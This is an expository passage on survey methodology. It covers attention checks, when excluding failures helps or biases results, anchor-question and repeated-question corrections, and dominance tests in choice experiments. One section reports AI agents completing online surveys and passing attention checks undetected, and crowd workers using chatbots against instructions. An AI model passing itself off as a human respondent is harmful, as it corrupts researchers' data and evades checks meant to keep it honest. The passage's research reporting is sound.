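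It is unclear how many people fail attention checks on purpose. In *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023) gave some members of a German panel an instructed-response item and then asked whether they had noticed the instruction. Of those who failed, 18% said they had deliberately ignored it, 31% said they had not noticed one, and 51% wrongly said they had followed it. The 18% is far below the 61% in the other study, and people's accounts of a check they have just failed are hard to trust.

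A better test compares different checks in the same population. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,900 people in Germany and 3,800 in Sweden to different checks or to none, so the groups should have been equally attentive on average. Their failure rates were very different:

| Check | Failed in Germany | Failed in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer "Strongly disagree", then asked whether "I am an attentive person" is true | 33% | 31% |
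| The same instruction without the contradictory question | not tested | 6% |
| Asked whether "I am currently taking part in a survey" is true | 18% | 1% |
| Count the zeros in a table | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Add 2 and 3 | 2.2% | 0% |

If a third of the German panel had been paying no attention, far more than 0.4% would have miscounted the zeros. A counting task may make people more attentive, but that can't explain the difference between the two Swedish versions of the instructed response, which differ only in their wording. An attentive person has a good reason to agree with the statement "I am an attentive person". Removing the contradiction between that statement and the instruction cut failures from 31% to 6%, so about four fifths of the failures on the original version came from its wording.

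Confusing instructions can produce even higher failure rates. The polling firm Morning Consult told people to choose one item from a list, then to ignore that instruction and choose two particular items. More than half failed, many of them by choosing only one of the two.

The Swedish respondents answered a second check later in the survey. Of those who had failed the first, 74% passed the second, compared with 86% of those who had passed the first. One check is therefore a poor way to sort people into attentive and inattentive, much as a few easy trials could not establish a single child's lapse rate.

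Some checks identify people who also answer badly in other ways. Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, found that people who failed instructed response items were more likely to rush, skip questions, contradict themselves and give the same answer to every item in a list. The case for instructional manipulation checks is weaker. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Instructional Manipulation Checks* (2024) compared them with other measures of carelessness in two samples totalling 762 people. The checks agreed poorly with the other measures, were only weakly related to whether people could recognise what the study had been about, and added nothing to existing measures. The paper advises against using them to detect careless answers.

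### When exclusion adds power

Whether dropping people helps an experiment depends on how many fail and how much the treatment affects them. Let f be the share who fail, and let r be the effect of the treatment on them, as a fraction of its effect on those who pass. A study's power depends on the ratio of the effect to its standard error. If answers vary equally in both groups, this ratio is proportional to

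1 − f + f·r with everyone included, and √(1 − f) with only those who pass.

The first expression is smaller when failures dilute the effect, and the second is below one because the sample has shrunk. If 40% fail, the two are equal when r is about 0.44, so excluding people who fail helps only if the treatment has less than 44% of its usual effect on them.

A large test by Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues found results close to this break-even point. It covered 66 online studies with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom failed a check placed after the experiment. The average effect was 0.06 among those who passed and 0.02 among those who failed, so r is one third. By the formula, exclusion would improve the ratio by about 6%, as much as recruiting 12% more people would. Because the published effects are rounded, the true gain in the ratio could be anywhere from zero to about 12%.

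The results for individual studies fit this estimate. Of the 66 effects, 57 were statistically significant with everyone included. The total was also 57 after the exclusions, because two effects became significant and two stopped being significant. Among the people who failed the checks, 22 effects were significant in the expected direction, which would be very unlikely if they had all been clicking at random.

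The kind of check mattered more. Questions about what people had just read in the experiment best separated strong responders from weak ones. Blunt instructed responses did so less well, and checks with a hidden instruction, the kind Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced, made no difference. Of the three, only the questions about the experiment measure whether people took in the treatment itself.

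### When exclusion improves accuracy

Experiments compare groups, but many surveys try to estimate what share of a population does or believes something. Muller, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *It's a Trap!*, tested whether excluding people who fail attention checks makes such estimates more accurate. They surveyed 3,539 members of an American probability-based panel, which recruits by random sampling instead of letting people sign themselves up. Some respondents saw two plain instructed-response items, some saw two that began with an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about politics, and some saw neither. On the first check, 13% failed the disguised version, compared with 7% for the plain one.

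The survey also included twelve questions whose national figures were known, such as whether people were married or owned their home. With everyone included, the estimates were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed either check and reweighted the sample, the average error was 3.7 points. The difference is too small to show that excluding people made the estimates worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

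A possible reason is that random answers from a few respondents change a percentage only slightly. If 10% of respondents toss a coin on every yes-or-no question, a true figure of 70% becomes 68%. Inattention on this scale can't explain the survey's largest error, which was 14 points on the share of people in excellent or very good health, so removing inattentive respondents can't correct it.

The checks may also have flagged the wrong people. Muller and colleagues asked about life satisfaction twice, in slightly different words, and those who failed a check were no more likely to contradict themselves than those who passed (10.3% and 11.6%). The fastest 2.5% of respondents failed most often (22%), but the slowest four fifths failed more often (12%) than those in between (5% to 7%). Of those who failed the first check, about 40% said its purpose had confused them at least somewhat, compared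 with 16% of those who passed. Some slow respondents may have failed because they were struggling with the question.

Careless answers distort estimates of rare behaviour far more than estimates of common behaviour. If 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, a true rate of 70% becomes 68%, but a true rate of zero becomes 5%, which in a national survey would represent millions of people. In 2020, an online study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. Attempts to replicate it found serious problems with data quality, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

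Leib Litman, who cofounded CloudResearch and co-wrote one of the replications, found that problematic respondents say yes more often than no, possibly because a yes can qualify them for more paid surveys. Bogus items catch people who say yes to everything, who are the ones making rare claims look more common than they are. These items are most useful in opt-in samples, where people sign themselves up and some do so only for the money.

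### Who gets removed

Excluding respondents who fail checks also changes the makeup of the sample. In the American panel, 8% of white respondents failed a check, compared with 16% of Black and 24% of Latino respondents. The failure rate was 23% among people who had not finished high school and 7% among college graduates, and it fell steadily as income rose. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) also found that less educated respondents, Black respondents, men and young people failed more often. Alvarez and colleagues (2019) reported a similar pattern. The relationship with age is less consistent, since people over 60 had the highest failure rate in the American panel.

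Researchers usually restore the balance by giving more weight to the remaining members of each group. This works only if the people who passed resemble the people in their group who failed. For example, Latino respondents who read English easily are more likely to pass, and their answers are then used to represent those who don't read it easily. This problem may have affected the panel results. After the exclusions and reweighting, the error in the share of people who speak another language at home rose from 1.5 to 2.5 points, although a change of that size in one item among twelve could be chance.

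Rettig and Blom (2024) studied whether members of another probability-based panel read a text. They conclude that removing inattentive people is likely to bias the sample, and recommend shorter questions instead. Hansen, Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Summarizing Literature Review of IMCs in Probability-based Web Panels*, advise extreme caution for the same reason. They add that a panel depends on members who come back for years, and that some of them find trick questions confusing or offensive. The next section describes methods that correct for inattention without excluding anyone.

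Excluding respondents who fail an attention check can bias an experiment's result even when the sample doesn't need to be representative. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* shows that simply dropping them may be invalid when something affects both their attention and the outcome. Suppose that people who already care about animals read more of a text about farming and also eat less meat. Those who pass the check will then have unusual eating habits, and the effect measured among them may not hold for the other respondents. The paper recommends adjusting for such characteristics, which requires the researcher to have identified and measured them.

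Dropping people who fail a check placed after the treatment can also undo the random assignment that made the groups comparable. If an upsetting text makes squeamish people stop reading, more of them will fail the check and be dropped from the group that received it than from the group that read something bland.

### AI systems that pass

Passing an attention check no longer shows that a person read the question, only that something processed the text. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes an AI agent that completed surveys with coherent answers and passed their attention checks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch human error, and that language models are good at following complicated instructions.

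Excluding people who fail attention checks may therefore increase the share of responses that come from AI agents. Suppose that 10% of responses come from agents that always pass, and that 30% of the people fail. Of every 100 responses, the exclusions leave 63 from people and 10 from agents, so the agents' share rises from 10% to about 14%.

Researchers disagree about how many survey responses come from AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used tests designed to detect AI instead of inattention. They first gave the survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in the summer of 2026. If the tests caught every agent, correcting for this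 false-alarm rate gives AI shares of about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. These estimates are rough because each platform supplied only 76 to 205 responses, and people working alone at home may fail for reasons that don't arise in front of a researcher.

A Prolific-funded study found much less, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, but chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the flagged answers may have come from old-fashioned scripts. The study recruited people with good records on their platforms, which probably lowered the figures. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool.

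In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that it is much easier for a bot to complete a survey than to join a panel, build a credible history and stay undetected over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound, and the low bot rates on some platforms support it. Litman's team invited suspected bots to video interviews and found that many were people in other countries who were answering surveys for money. Many of these people spoke little English.

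A person who asks a chatbot for help is an intermediate case between a careless person and an autonomous agent. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which up to 24% of crowd workers used language models for a task after researchers had asked them not to. In the paper's own pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Neither figure is for annotators who compare AI responses. If those annotators used a chatbot, easy control items would be unlikely to reveal it, because a language model can tell a sound answer from a page of garbled text. The annotators would pass these checks while submitting the model's choices on the difficult pairs.

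## Correcting survey estimates with anchor questions and repeated tasks

A researcher who knows how many answers are random can correct for them without knowing who gave them. This avoids a weakness of attention checks, which must classify people as attentive or inattentive based on one or two questions. Political scientists have developed two ways to estimate the error rate within the survey itself. One is to add a control item that closely resembles the question of interest, and the other is to ask the same question twice.

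### Anchor questions for sensitive topics

Few people will tell a pollster that they would bribe a police officer. The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, lets them answer without admitting anything. A survey in Costa Rica showed people two statements, one about being willing to pay a bribe to avoid a traffic ticket and one about having a mother born in October, November or December, and asked them to choose between "both or neither is true" and "only one is true". The pollster doesn't know when anyone's mother was born, so neither answer reveals whether a person would pay a bribe.

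The pollster knows how common such birthdays are and can use this to estimate how many people would pay a bribe. In an invented survey, the harmless statement is true of 15% of people. If nobody would pay a bribe, 85% should choose "both or neither", or "same" for short. If everybody would, 15% should choose it. Each additional 1% of people who would pay a bribe lowers the share choosing "same" by 0.7 percentage points, so if 70% choose "same", the estimate is (85 − 70)/0.7, or about 21%.

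The instructions are awkward, however, and not everyone follows them. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2021), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, cite estimates that 12% to 30% of people answer crosswise questions at random. These answers pull the "same" share towards 50%, as more bribery would. If 20% of people answered at random and nobody would pay a bribe, the estimated rate would still be 10%.

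Their solution is an anchor question, a control item in the same format. Its sensitive statement is true of practically nobody, such as having paid a bribe to get to the top of the waiting list for an organ transplant. Let a be the share of people who are attentive, p the share for whom the harmless statement is true, and s the share who choose "same" on the anchor. Attentive people choose "same" whenever the harmless statement is false, and the others do so half the time:

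s = a·(1 − p) + (1 − a)/2

Solving for the attentive share gives

a = (s − ½)/(½ − p)

If p is 0.15 and 78% choose "same" on the anchor, a is 0.28/0.35, or 0.80, and the lapse rate is 20%. On the bribery question, 70% chose "same". Inattentive people account for 10 of those percentage points and the attentive 80% account for the other 60, so three quarters of attentive people chose "same". The corrected estimate of bribery is (85 − 75)/0.7, or about 14%, which is a third lower than the estimate that ignores random answers.

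The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the attentive share is itself an estimate. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error in this example rises from about 2 percentage points to 3. A rarer harmless statement would improve precision but weaken privacy, because answering "only one is true" would more strongly suggest that the sensitive statement is the true one. If 80% of people are attentive, Atsusaka and Stevenson calculate that a survey needs about 400 respondents to distinguish a true rate of 10% from zero when p, the probability that the harmless statement is true, is 0.1, and about 1,400 when p is 0.3.

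They also examined how random answers might have affected existing research. Without anchor questions in the old surveys, they could not measure inattention, so they recalculated 49 published estimates from 21 studies under a range of assumed rates. If 20% or more of respondents were inattentive, many of the studies would no longer show a significant difference between the crosswise model and asking people directly. This is a problem for the method because researchers often take a higher estimate as a sign that people are answering more honestly, but random answers also raise the estimate whenever the true rate is below one half.

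### When an anchor misleads

The correction depends on the anchor and the sensitive question attracting the same kind of errors. The invented survey shows how far the result could be off if they don't:

| What goes wrong | True rate when the correction gives 14% |
|---|---|
| Inattentive people choose "same" 60% of the time | 16% |
| 80% are attentive on the anchor, but only 70% on the sensitive question | 9% |
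| 80% are attentive on the anchor, but 90% on the sensitive question | 18% |
| 3% of attentive people answer as if the anchor statement were true of them | 16% |
| 30% of inattentive people would pay a bribe | 17% |

A survey can largely prevent the first problem by randomizing the order of the answers. Inattentive people tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so half of them will then choose "same" even without reading the question.

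Unequal attention is a more serious problem and is harder to rule out. A statement about bribing one's way to an organ transplant may startle people into reading carefully. The anchor would then understate inattention on the other question, and the corrected rate would remain too high. Or people may find the statement so absurd that they stop taking the survey seriously, which would make the corrected rate too low. Atsusaka and Stevenson recommend an anchor of similar length, topic and sensitivity, and suggest comparing how long people spend on each question. They also recommend randomizing the order of the questions, in case reading about one kind of bribe changes what people admit about another.

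An anchor question can attract false answers even from attentive respondents. The "Anarchy Party of Texas" doesn't exist, so nobody voted for it in 2020, but some anarchists might claim they did. The researcher would then count them as inattentive and overcorrect the estimate. A fictional party with a more neutral name would be safer.

Even a perfect anchor provides no information about the people who answered at random, because their answers don't depend on whether they have the sensitive trait. Atsusaka and Stevenson report simulations in which the correction recovers the true rate even when inattentive people are much more likely to have the trait, but this can only hold for the rate among attentive people. Excluding inattentive people has the same limitation, and also risks excluding attentive people by mistake.

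Earlier proposals estimated inattention by asking people whether they had answered at random. In the simulations, this worked only if nobody lied. *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences* extends anchors to ranking questions, using tasks with a known correct order to estimate how many people rank items at random.

### Asking the same question twice

Many questions about preferences can't serve as anchors, because no answer is right for everyone. Researchers can still estimate an error rate by repeating a question, as in Birnbaum's model. Economists use repeats to test whether an apparently irrational choice was a slip, and AI researchers have begun to repeat comparisons of AI responses. Some of the most extensive evidence comes from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles, such as two election candidates with randomly chosen parties,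 ages and policies.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. Each of the 3,289 participants took part in two studies. In each study, they chose between profiles in five pairs, then saw the first pair again with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, they chose the same profile 77% of the time, ranging from 73% to 81% across the studies. Everyone in the sample had already passed an attention check, so passing one does not guarantee reliable answers.

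In Birnbaum's model, a person's two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. If τ is the flip rate, the agreement rate is

R = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2R − 1))/2

An agreement rate of 75% implies a flip rate of 14.6%. The flip rate is lower than the 25% share of people who switched because a single error on either occasion makes the answers disagree.

If 60% of people chose a profile, the share who prefer it is (0.60 − 0.146)/(1 − 2 × 0.146), or 64%. Differences between two such shares grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2τ), which is 1.41 when τ = 0.146. At the agreement rates in the eight studies, the correction would increase estimated effects by between 28% and 47%. Their standard errors grow by at least the same factor, so the corrected effects are no more certain.

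Repeating a whole study would not reveal this problem, because two studies with the same flip rate will shrink the true effects by the same amount and agree very closely. Across the eight replications, the median correlation between the original and new effects was 0.9.

A researcher who didn't repeat a question can sometimes still estimate the agreement rate. In the housing study, two pairs shown to the same person could differ in anywhere from three to all seven attributes. The fewer attributes differed, the more often people made the same choice. Clayton and colleagues fitted a straight line to this pattern and extended it to zero differences, where the two pairs would be identical. In all eight studies, the result was close to the agreement rate they had measured directly. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and they recommend repeating a question where possible.

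### Comparing groups with different flip rates

Errors shrink differences between profiles but can also create apparent differences between groups of people. In an experiment with news headlines, Clayton and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 repeated their choices 63% of the time, compared with 87% of people aged 55 and over. These rates imply flip rates of about 24% and 7%. If 70% of both groups really preferred the same headline, only 60% of the younger group would choose it, against 67% of the older group. A researcher could easily mistake this gap for a real difference in preference. Even if 75% of the younger group preferred the headline and the older group stayed at 70%, the younger group would still appear less keen on it.

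To see how often this matters, Clayton and colleagues calculated 4,422 differences between groups in the eight studies, with and without a correction for each group's flip rate. About 82% of the differences grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. Some of the reversals probably involve differences that were already close to zero, but a few concern published findings. In one study, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, and the correction reversed this. In another, a gap of four percentage points between men and women over immigrants who had previously entered the country illegally fell to half a point, a difference that could be due to chance.

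### When repeats mislead

The formula assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent and that everyone has the same flip rate. For an invented survey with an agreement rate of 75% and a choice share of 60%, these are the true shares under other assumptions:

| What happens | True share when the correction gives 64% |
|---|---|
| Half of people never err and half toss a coin every time | 70% |
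| 10% of people always click on the left, and the profiles stay in place | 67% |
| 5% of people misunderstand the task and answer the wrong way round both times | 66% |
| 10% of people remember their first answer and repeat it | 65% |
| 5% of people really change their minds between the two questions | 63% |

Most of these problems make the correction too small, because anything that leads people to repeat an error makes them look more reliable than they are.

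Differences between people have the largest effect in the table. If half of them never err and the other half answer by coin toss, the first half always repeat their answers and the second half do so 50% of the time. The overall agreement rate is 75%, the same as if everyone had a flip rate of 14.6%, but the average flip rate is 25%. An anchor question avoids this problem because it measures the average directly. Real surveys probably fall between these two cases. In an early sample of 205 people, those who passed attention checks repeated their choices 81% of the time and those who failed did so 69% of the time, so those who failed made more errors, but those who passed still made many. Estimating a flip rate for each age group helps, but it doesn't account for differences between people of the same age.

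Memory seems to be a smaller problem. Clayton and colleagues report that none of the 9,472 people in their surveys said they noticed a repeated pair. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the survey that asked people to explain their repeated choice had only 134 respondents, and it asked about their reasoning, not whether they had seen the pair before. In three other samples, agreement was two to three percentage points higher when the profiles kept their places than when they swapped sides. Either a little memory or a habit of clicking on one side could explain this. Swapping the profiles is safer because someone who always clicks on the left then contradicts themselves instead of appearing perfectly consistent.

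The flip rate might also depend on the question. To test this, Clayton and colleagues measured agreement on 48 pairs of headlines in two separate samples. Pairs with high agreement in one sample were only slightly more likely to have high agreement in the other (a correlation of 0.23, which could be due to chance). A correlation of that size would suggest that the pairs' true agreement rates had a standard deviation of about three percentage points, which would hardly affect the correction.

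Self-agreement varied more in other experiments from the same project. When candidates had no party labels, people agreed with themselves 7 to 16 points more often if each candidate's policies were consistently liberal or conservative than if they were mixed. Clayton and colleagues consider such mixtures unrealistic in American elections. But comparisons of AI responses can easily include both obvious choices and very close ones, so a single flip rate would not fit them all. If 90% of people chose one response, a flip rate of 14.6% would give a corrected share of 107%, which is impossible. Any observed share above 85.4% would mean that the flip rate for that pair was below 14.6%.

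### Are all reversals errors?

The correction treats every inconsistency as a mistake, but people may also switch because they find the options almost equally good. If everyone finds profile A very slightly better and chooses it 60% of the time, each person's two answers to a repeated task will agree 52% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 40% and a corrected share of 100%. The corrected share is right in that everyone leans towards A, but the uncorrected 60% is the better prediction of the next vote, and 100% is badly misleading as a measure of how much better A is.

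Clayton and colleagues accept that researchers should not apply the correction if choices vary only because the value people place on each option fluctuates. They reject this explanation for most conjoint experiments because people often violate standard theories of rational choice, the stakes are low, and respondents describe the differences between profiles as subtle. But subtle differences would also make attentive people waver, so the last reason could equally support the opposite conclusion. Repeated questions alone cannot distinguish mistakes from fluctuating preferences, but adding a few pairs with an obvious answer would help.

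## Dominated options in choice experiments

Health economists already mix pairs with an obvious answer into their surveys. To learn what patients would give up for a better treatment, they run discrete choice experiments, which resemble conjoint experiments. People choose between treatments that differ in a few attributes, such as effectiveness, risk and price, and the researcher works out from their choices how much each attribute matters. An invented survey about back pain contains these two pairs:

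| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of relief | 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk of a serious side effect | 5% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Price | $40 | $20 | $20 | $40 |

The choice between A and B is an ordinary question, because A offers a better chance of relief but costs more and carries more risk. The choice between C and D is a dominance test. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. C is as effective as D but safer and cheaper, so D is dominated and anyone who chooses it fails the test.

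Suppose the researcher fits the choice formula to many ordinary pairs, with no lapses and β set to one, and finds that ten more points of relief add 0.8 to a treatment's value, while each point of risk subtracts 0.3 and each $10 subtracts 0.25. People would therefore pay $12 to avoid one percentage point of risk, the kind of estimate these experiments are meant to produce. A is worth 1.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.2 more than B, so 55% of people would choose A. C is worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 more than D, so 80% would choose C and 20% would fail the dominance test, even though the model includes no inattentive people.

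### How often people fail

*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015, 28 of which included a dominance test. The available failure rates ranged from 0% to 21%, and only one was above 10%. In that study, neither option dominated the other, and the fitted model predicted almost exactly the observed split in choices.

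A comparison of predicted and actual failure rates for 14 dominance tests found that fewer people failed than the model predicted in seven tests, and more did in two. In a British study of diabetes drugs, the model predicted that 26% would fail, but only 4% did. A likely reason for the overprediction is that a model fitted to everyone at once treats disagreement as noise. If half the patients care mostly about relief and the other half about side effects, their choices between a drug with more relief and one with fewer side effects will look erratic, and the fitted weights will be small. Both halves will still prefer a drug that is better on both. The error term for ordinary pairs can therefore include genuine differences in preference that don't affect which option people prefer in a dominance test.

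Other evidence suggests that failures are more common. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, put the usual rate at 10% to 20%. Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, collected results from 55 data sets and found that people failed stability tests, which check for consistent answers, more often than any other kind. They also note that researchers rarely report such checks, so published rates may not be typical.

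Researchers disagree about what to do with people who fail. They excluded respondents based on the test in 13 of the 28 studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed. Dutch researchers dropped the 8% who failed in *Varying Opinions on Who Deserves Collectively Financed Health Care Services*. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of students in each profession chose a dominated option, and the researchers kept them all because their answers might reflect legitimate ways of deciding. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* that there is no standard for how many failed tests make a person's data unacceptable.

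### Deleting "irrational" answers

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, advise caution about deleting respondents. Researchers had been removing people who seemed to want less of something good, or who always decided by a single attribute. Lancsar and Louviere argue that some of these answers, though not necessarily all, express valid preferences. Deleting them can bias the sample and reduce the study's statistical power.

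Their subtitle asks whether researchers who do this are investigating preferences or imposing them. In the back pain survey, someone might choose D because they take the higher price as a sign of a better treatment. If the researcher removes everyone who thinks this way, the remaining data will overstate how much people like low prices, and the result will partly reflect the researcher's own assumption.

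In *Rationalising the 'irrational'* (2009), Ryan, Watson and Entwistle asked respondents to think aloud as they chose between medical tests. Some assumed that more expensive tests were of higher quality. The standard checks classed some respondents as irrational even though their spoken reasons made sense, often because they had inferred something that the question didn't mention.

Genie and colleagues report a more extreme case. They asked 626 people with heart failure to choose between two implanted devices and no device. In one practice question, both devices carried risks and offered no benefit, yet 54% chose one. The researchers told a random half of this group (170 people) that the device would not improve their daily activities and could kill them or cause complications, then let them choose again. Of those told, 71% still chose a device.

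These people were not clicking at random. Those who chose a device in the practice question then answered eight ordinary questions, in which they generally favoured devices that improved their physical functioning and avoided those with higher risks of death or complications. Those who already had an implanted device were less likely to turn one down. They may have believed that devices help in ways the survey didn't list, or disliked the idea of doing nothing. Excluding everyone who failed would have removed more than half the sample, including many of the people who most wanted a device.

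Some failures were probably mistakes. In six pilot interviews, three people chose a device, and all three said it was a mistake when the interviewer asked about it. An interviewer's question can hint that an answer is wrong, but 29% of those who saw the written message also changed their minds.

### The case for exclusion and the case for a better model

Someone who chose D without reading the question provides no information about back pain treatments. Random answers make the estimated weights less certain and pull them towards zero. Excluding people who answer at random would help, but a single dominance test misses about half of them. Genie and colleagues say these tests are poor at catching bad data and prone to flagging good data.

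Excluding people who fail also seems to make little difference to the results. Ten of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed compared results with and without them, and none found that excluding them changed the model. None of these studies had a known failure rate above 10%, so there were few people to exclude. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* reports an Australian survey of 161 people in which 9% failed a similar test and 23% gave a different answer when the same choice was repeated. Excluding either group left the main results much the same, and the researchers kept everyone.

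The alternative is to keep the answers and model the errors. Tervonen and colleagues suggest comparing the observed failure rate with the rate the fitted model predicts, and investigating if the observed rate is higher. This works only if the ordinary questions produced clear results. In one study of genetic testing, the estimated weights were so weak that the model predicted a failure rate of 49%, so almost any observed rate would have looked good by comparison.

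A more flexible model divides people into groups with different preferences and different levels of consistency. Genie and colleagues fitted such a model to the people who had chosen a device in the practice question and found that 63% strongly favoured devices, 21% favoured them but worried more about risk, and 16% leaned towards having none. This kind of model can represent a strong preference without treating it as an error. But it still has to separate consistency from strength of preference using choices alone, the problem control items were supposed to solve.

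### A mistake that most people make

Patients can reasonably disagree about which treatment is better. People have less reason to disagree about gambles for money, because the researcher can list every prize and its probability. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a higher chance for at least one amount.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum devised pairs of gambles in which most people choose the dominated one. The table shows one pair in two forms:

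| | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Combined form | 90% chance of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 10% of $12 |
| Split form | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $96, 5% of $14, 5% of $12 | 85% chance of $96, 5% of $90, 5% of $12, 5% of $12 |

The better gamble gives a 95% chance of winning at least $14 and a 90% chance of winning $96, compared with 90% and 85% for the worse one. Both give the same chance of winning at least $12 and the same chance of winning at least $90. The split form describes the same gambles but lists some prizes on two lines, so that participants can compare each line with the one opposite.

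In the first test, reported by Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, 73 of 100 students chose the worse gamble in the combined form. On average, the students said they would pay $9.40 to get it instead of the better one, although its average payout is 40 cents lower. Across four such pairs, students chose the dominated gamble 70% of the time. They were still attentive, since they got only 4% of answers wrong on the survey's 12 simple dominance tests, in which the gambles differed only in one prize or one probability. The researchers had excluded four people who failed more than two of these tests.

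Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, tried the two forms on 3,440 people. On average, they chose the worse gamble 64% of the time in the combined form and 12% of the time in the split form. The rates differed little whether people saw pie charts, lists of lottery tickets or coloured marbles. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, found rates of 68% and 18%.

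Birnbaum attributes the effect to people giving weight to each line of a gamble instead of adding up the probabilities. In the combined form, the worse gamble has two large prizes and one small one, while the better gamble has one large prize and two small ones. Birnbaum predicted the effect from this idea before anyone had tested it.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked 395 people which gamble was more likely to give a better outcome, to test whether people knowingly chose the worse one. Of the 305 who chose the worse gamble, 294 said it was more likely to turn out better, so their choice followed from a false belief rather than an unusual preference. People also weren't choosing arbitrarily between gambles they considered equal, since only 17 of another 401 people said they were indifferent when given that option.

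The researchers also tried to correct the belief with an animation that let people switch between the combined and split forms, showing that the gambles were the same. This lowered the share choosing the worse gamble from 70% to 59%, while the share in a group without the lesson hardly changed. Most people did not correct the mistake even after seeing why it was one, so checking whether someone would revise an answer doesn't identify every error.

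### Telling stable violations from slips

Repeat items can show whether people choose a dominated gamble by accident or consistently. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people face the same pair of gambles twice. Sixty choose the worse gamble both times, 20 choose it once and 20 never choose it, so 70% of all choices violate dominance.

Birnbaum's model of repeated answers, known as the true-and-error model, separates stable preferences from slips. A switching rate of 20% implies a flip rate e of 11.3%, and the true violation rate p follows from the overall share:

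0.70 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, so p = (0.70 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.226) = 0.76

About 76 of the 100 people really prefer the worse gamble. Some of them slipped and chose the better one, which is why only 70% of all choices went to the worse gamble. Two slips in a row are rare, so nearly all of the 60 people who violated dominance twice meant to.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that, among 402 people who had not seen a training animation, 219 chose the worse gamble both times, 95 chose it once and 88 never did. The model estimates that 72% of them truly preferred the worse gamble and that people chose against their own preference 14% of the time. Among those who had seen the animation, the estimated share who truly preferred the worse gamble was 63%, so the animation changed some people's preferences, not just how often they slipped.

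The calculation uses one flip rate for everyone. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) lets the rate differ between people who prefer the better gamble and people who prefer the worse one. Asking the same question twice then gives only a range for the true violation rate, which in the invented experiment could be anywhere from 55% to 82%. At the lower end, people who prefer the worse gamble never flip, while those who prefer the better one flip a third of the time. Because the whole range is above zero, the violations cannot all be accidents.

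*Risky decision making*, a 2016 study by Birnbaum and colleagues, found that people violated dominance steadily less often as they repeated the problems, which casts doubt on the assumption that preferences are stable during a short session.

Birnbaum warns that a "true" preference in this model need not be correct and may depend on how the experiment is set up. In an earlier experiment, 22 people answered each question 60 times. Two of them chose the dominated gamble on all 60 simple dominance tests, yet they were among the most consistent people in the experiment, with almost perfect consistency on 720 other trials. The dominated gamble always had the narrower range of prizes, and Birnbaum suspects that these two had learned to look for the "safe" option and did not compare the prizes one by one.

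### Trembles

Experimental economists often add a lapse rate, which they call a "tremble", to their models of risky choice. They need it because, in many of their theories, nobody prefers a dominated gamble. A person's taste for risk may vary from day to day, but if it always respects dominance, only a tremble can produce a dominated choice. On this view, a dominated pair is an ideal control item. If people choose at random between the two options when they tremble, an error rate of 4% means that they tremble 8% of the time.

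The estimate depends on the assumption that nobody prefers the dominated gamble. Birnbaum gives a hypothetical example in which 25% of choices violate dominance. If these were all trembles, people would have to be choosing at random half the time, and only about 6 in 100 would violate dominance both times they were asked. In the example 15 do, and the true-and-error model with a single flip rate estimates that 18% truly prefer the dominated gamble. Asking each person the question only once would not have revealed this.

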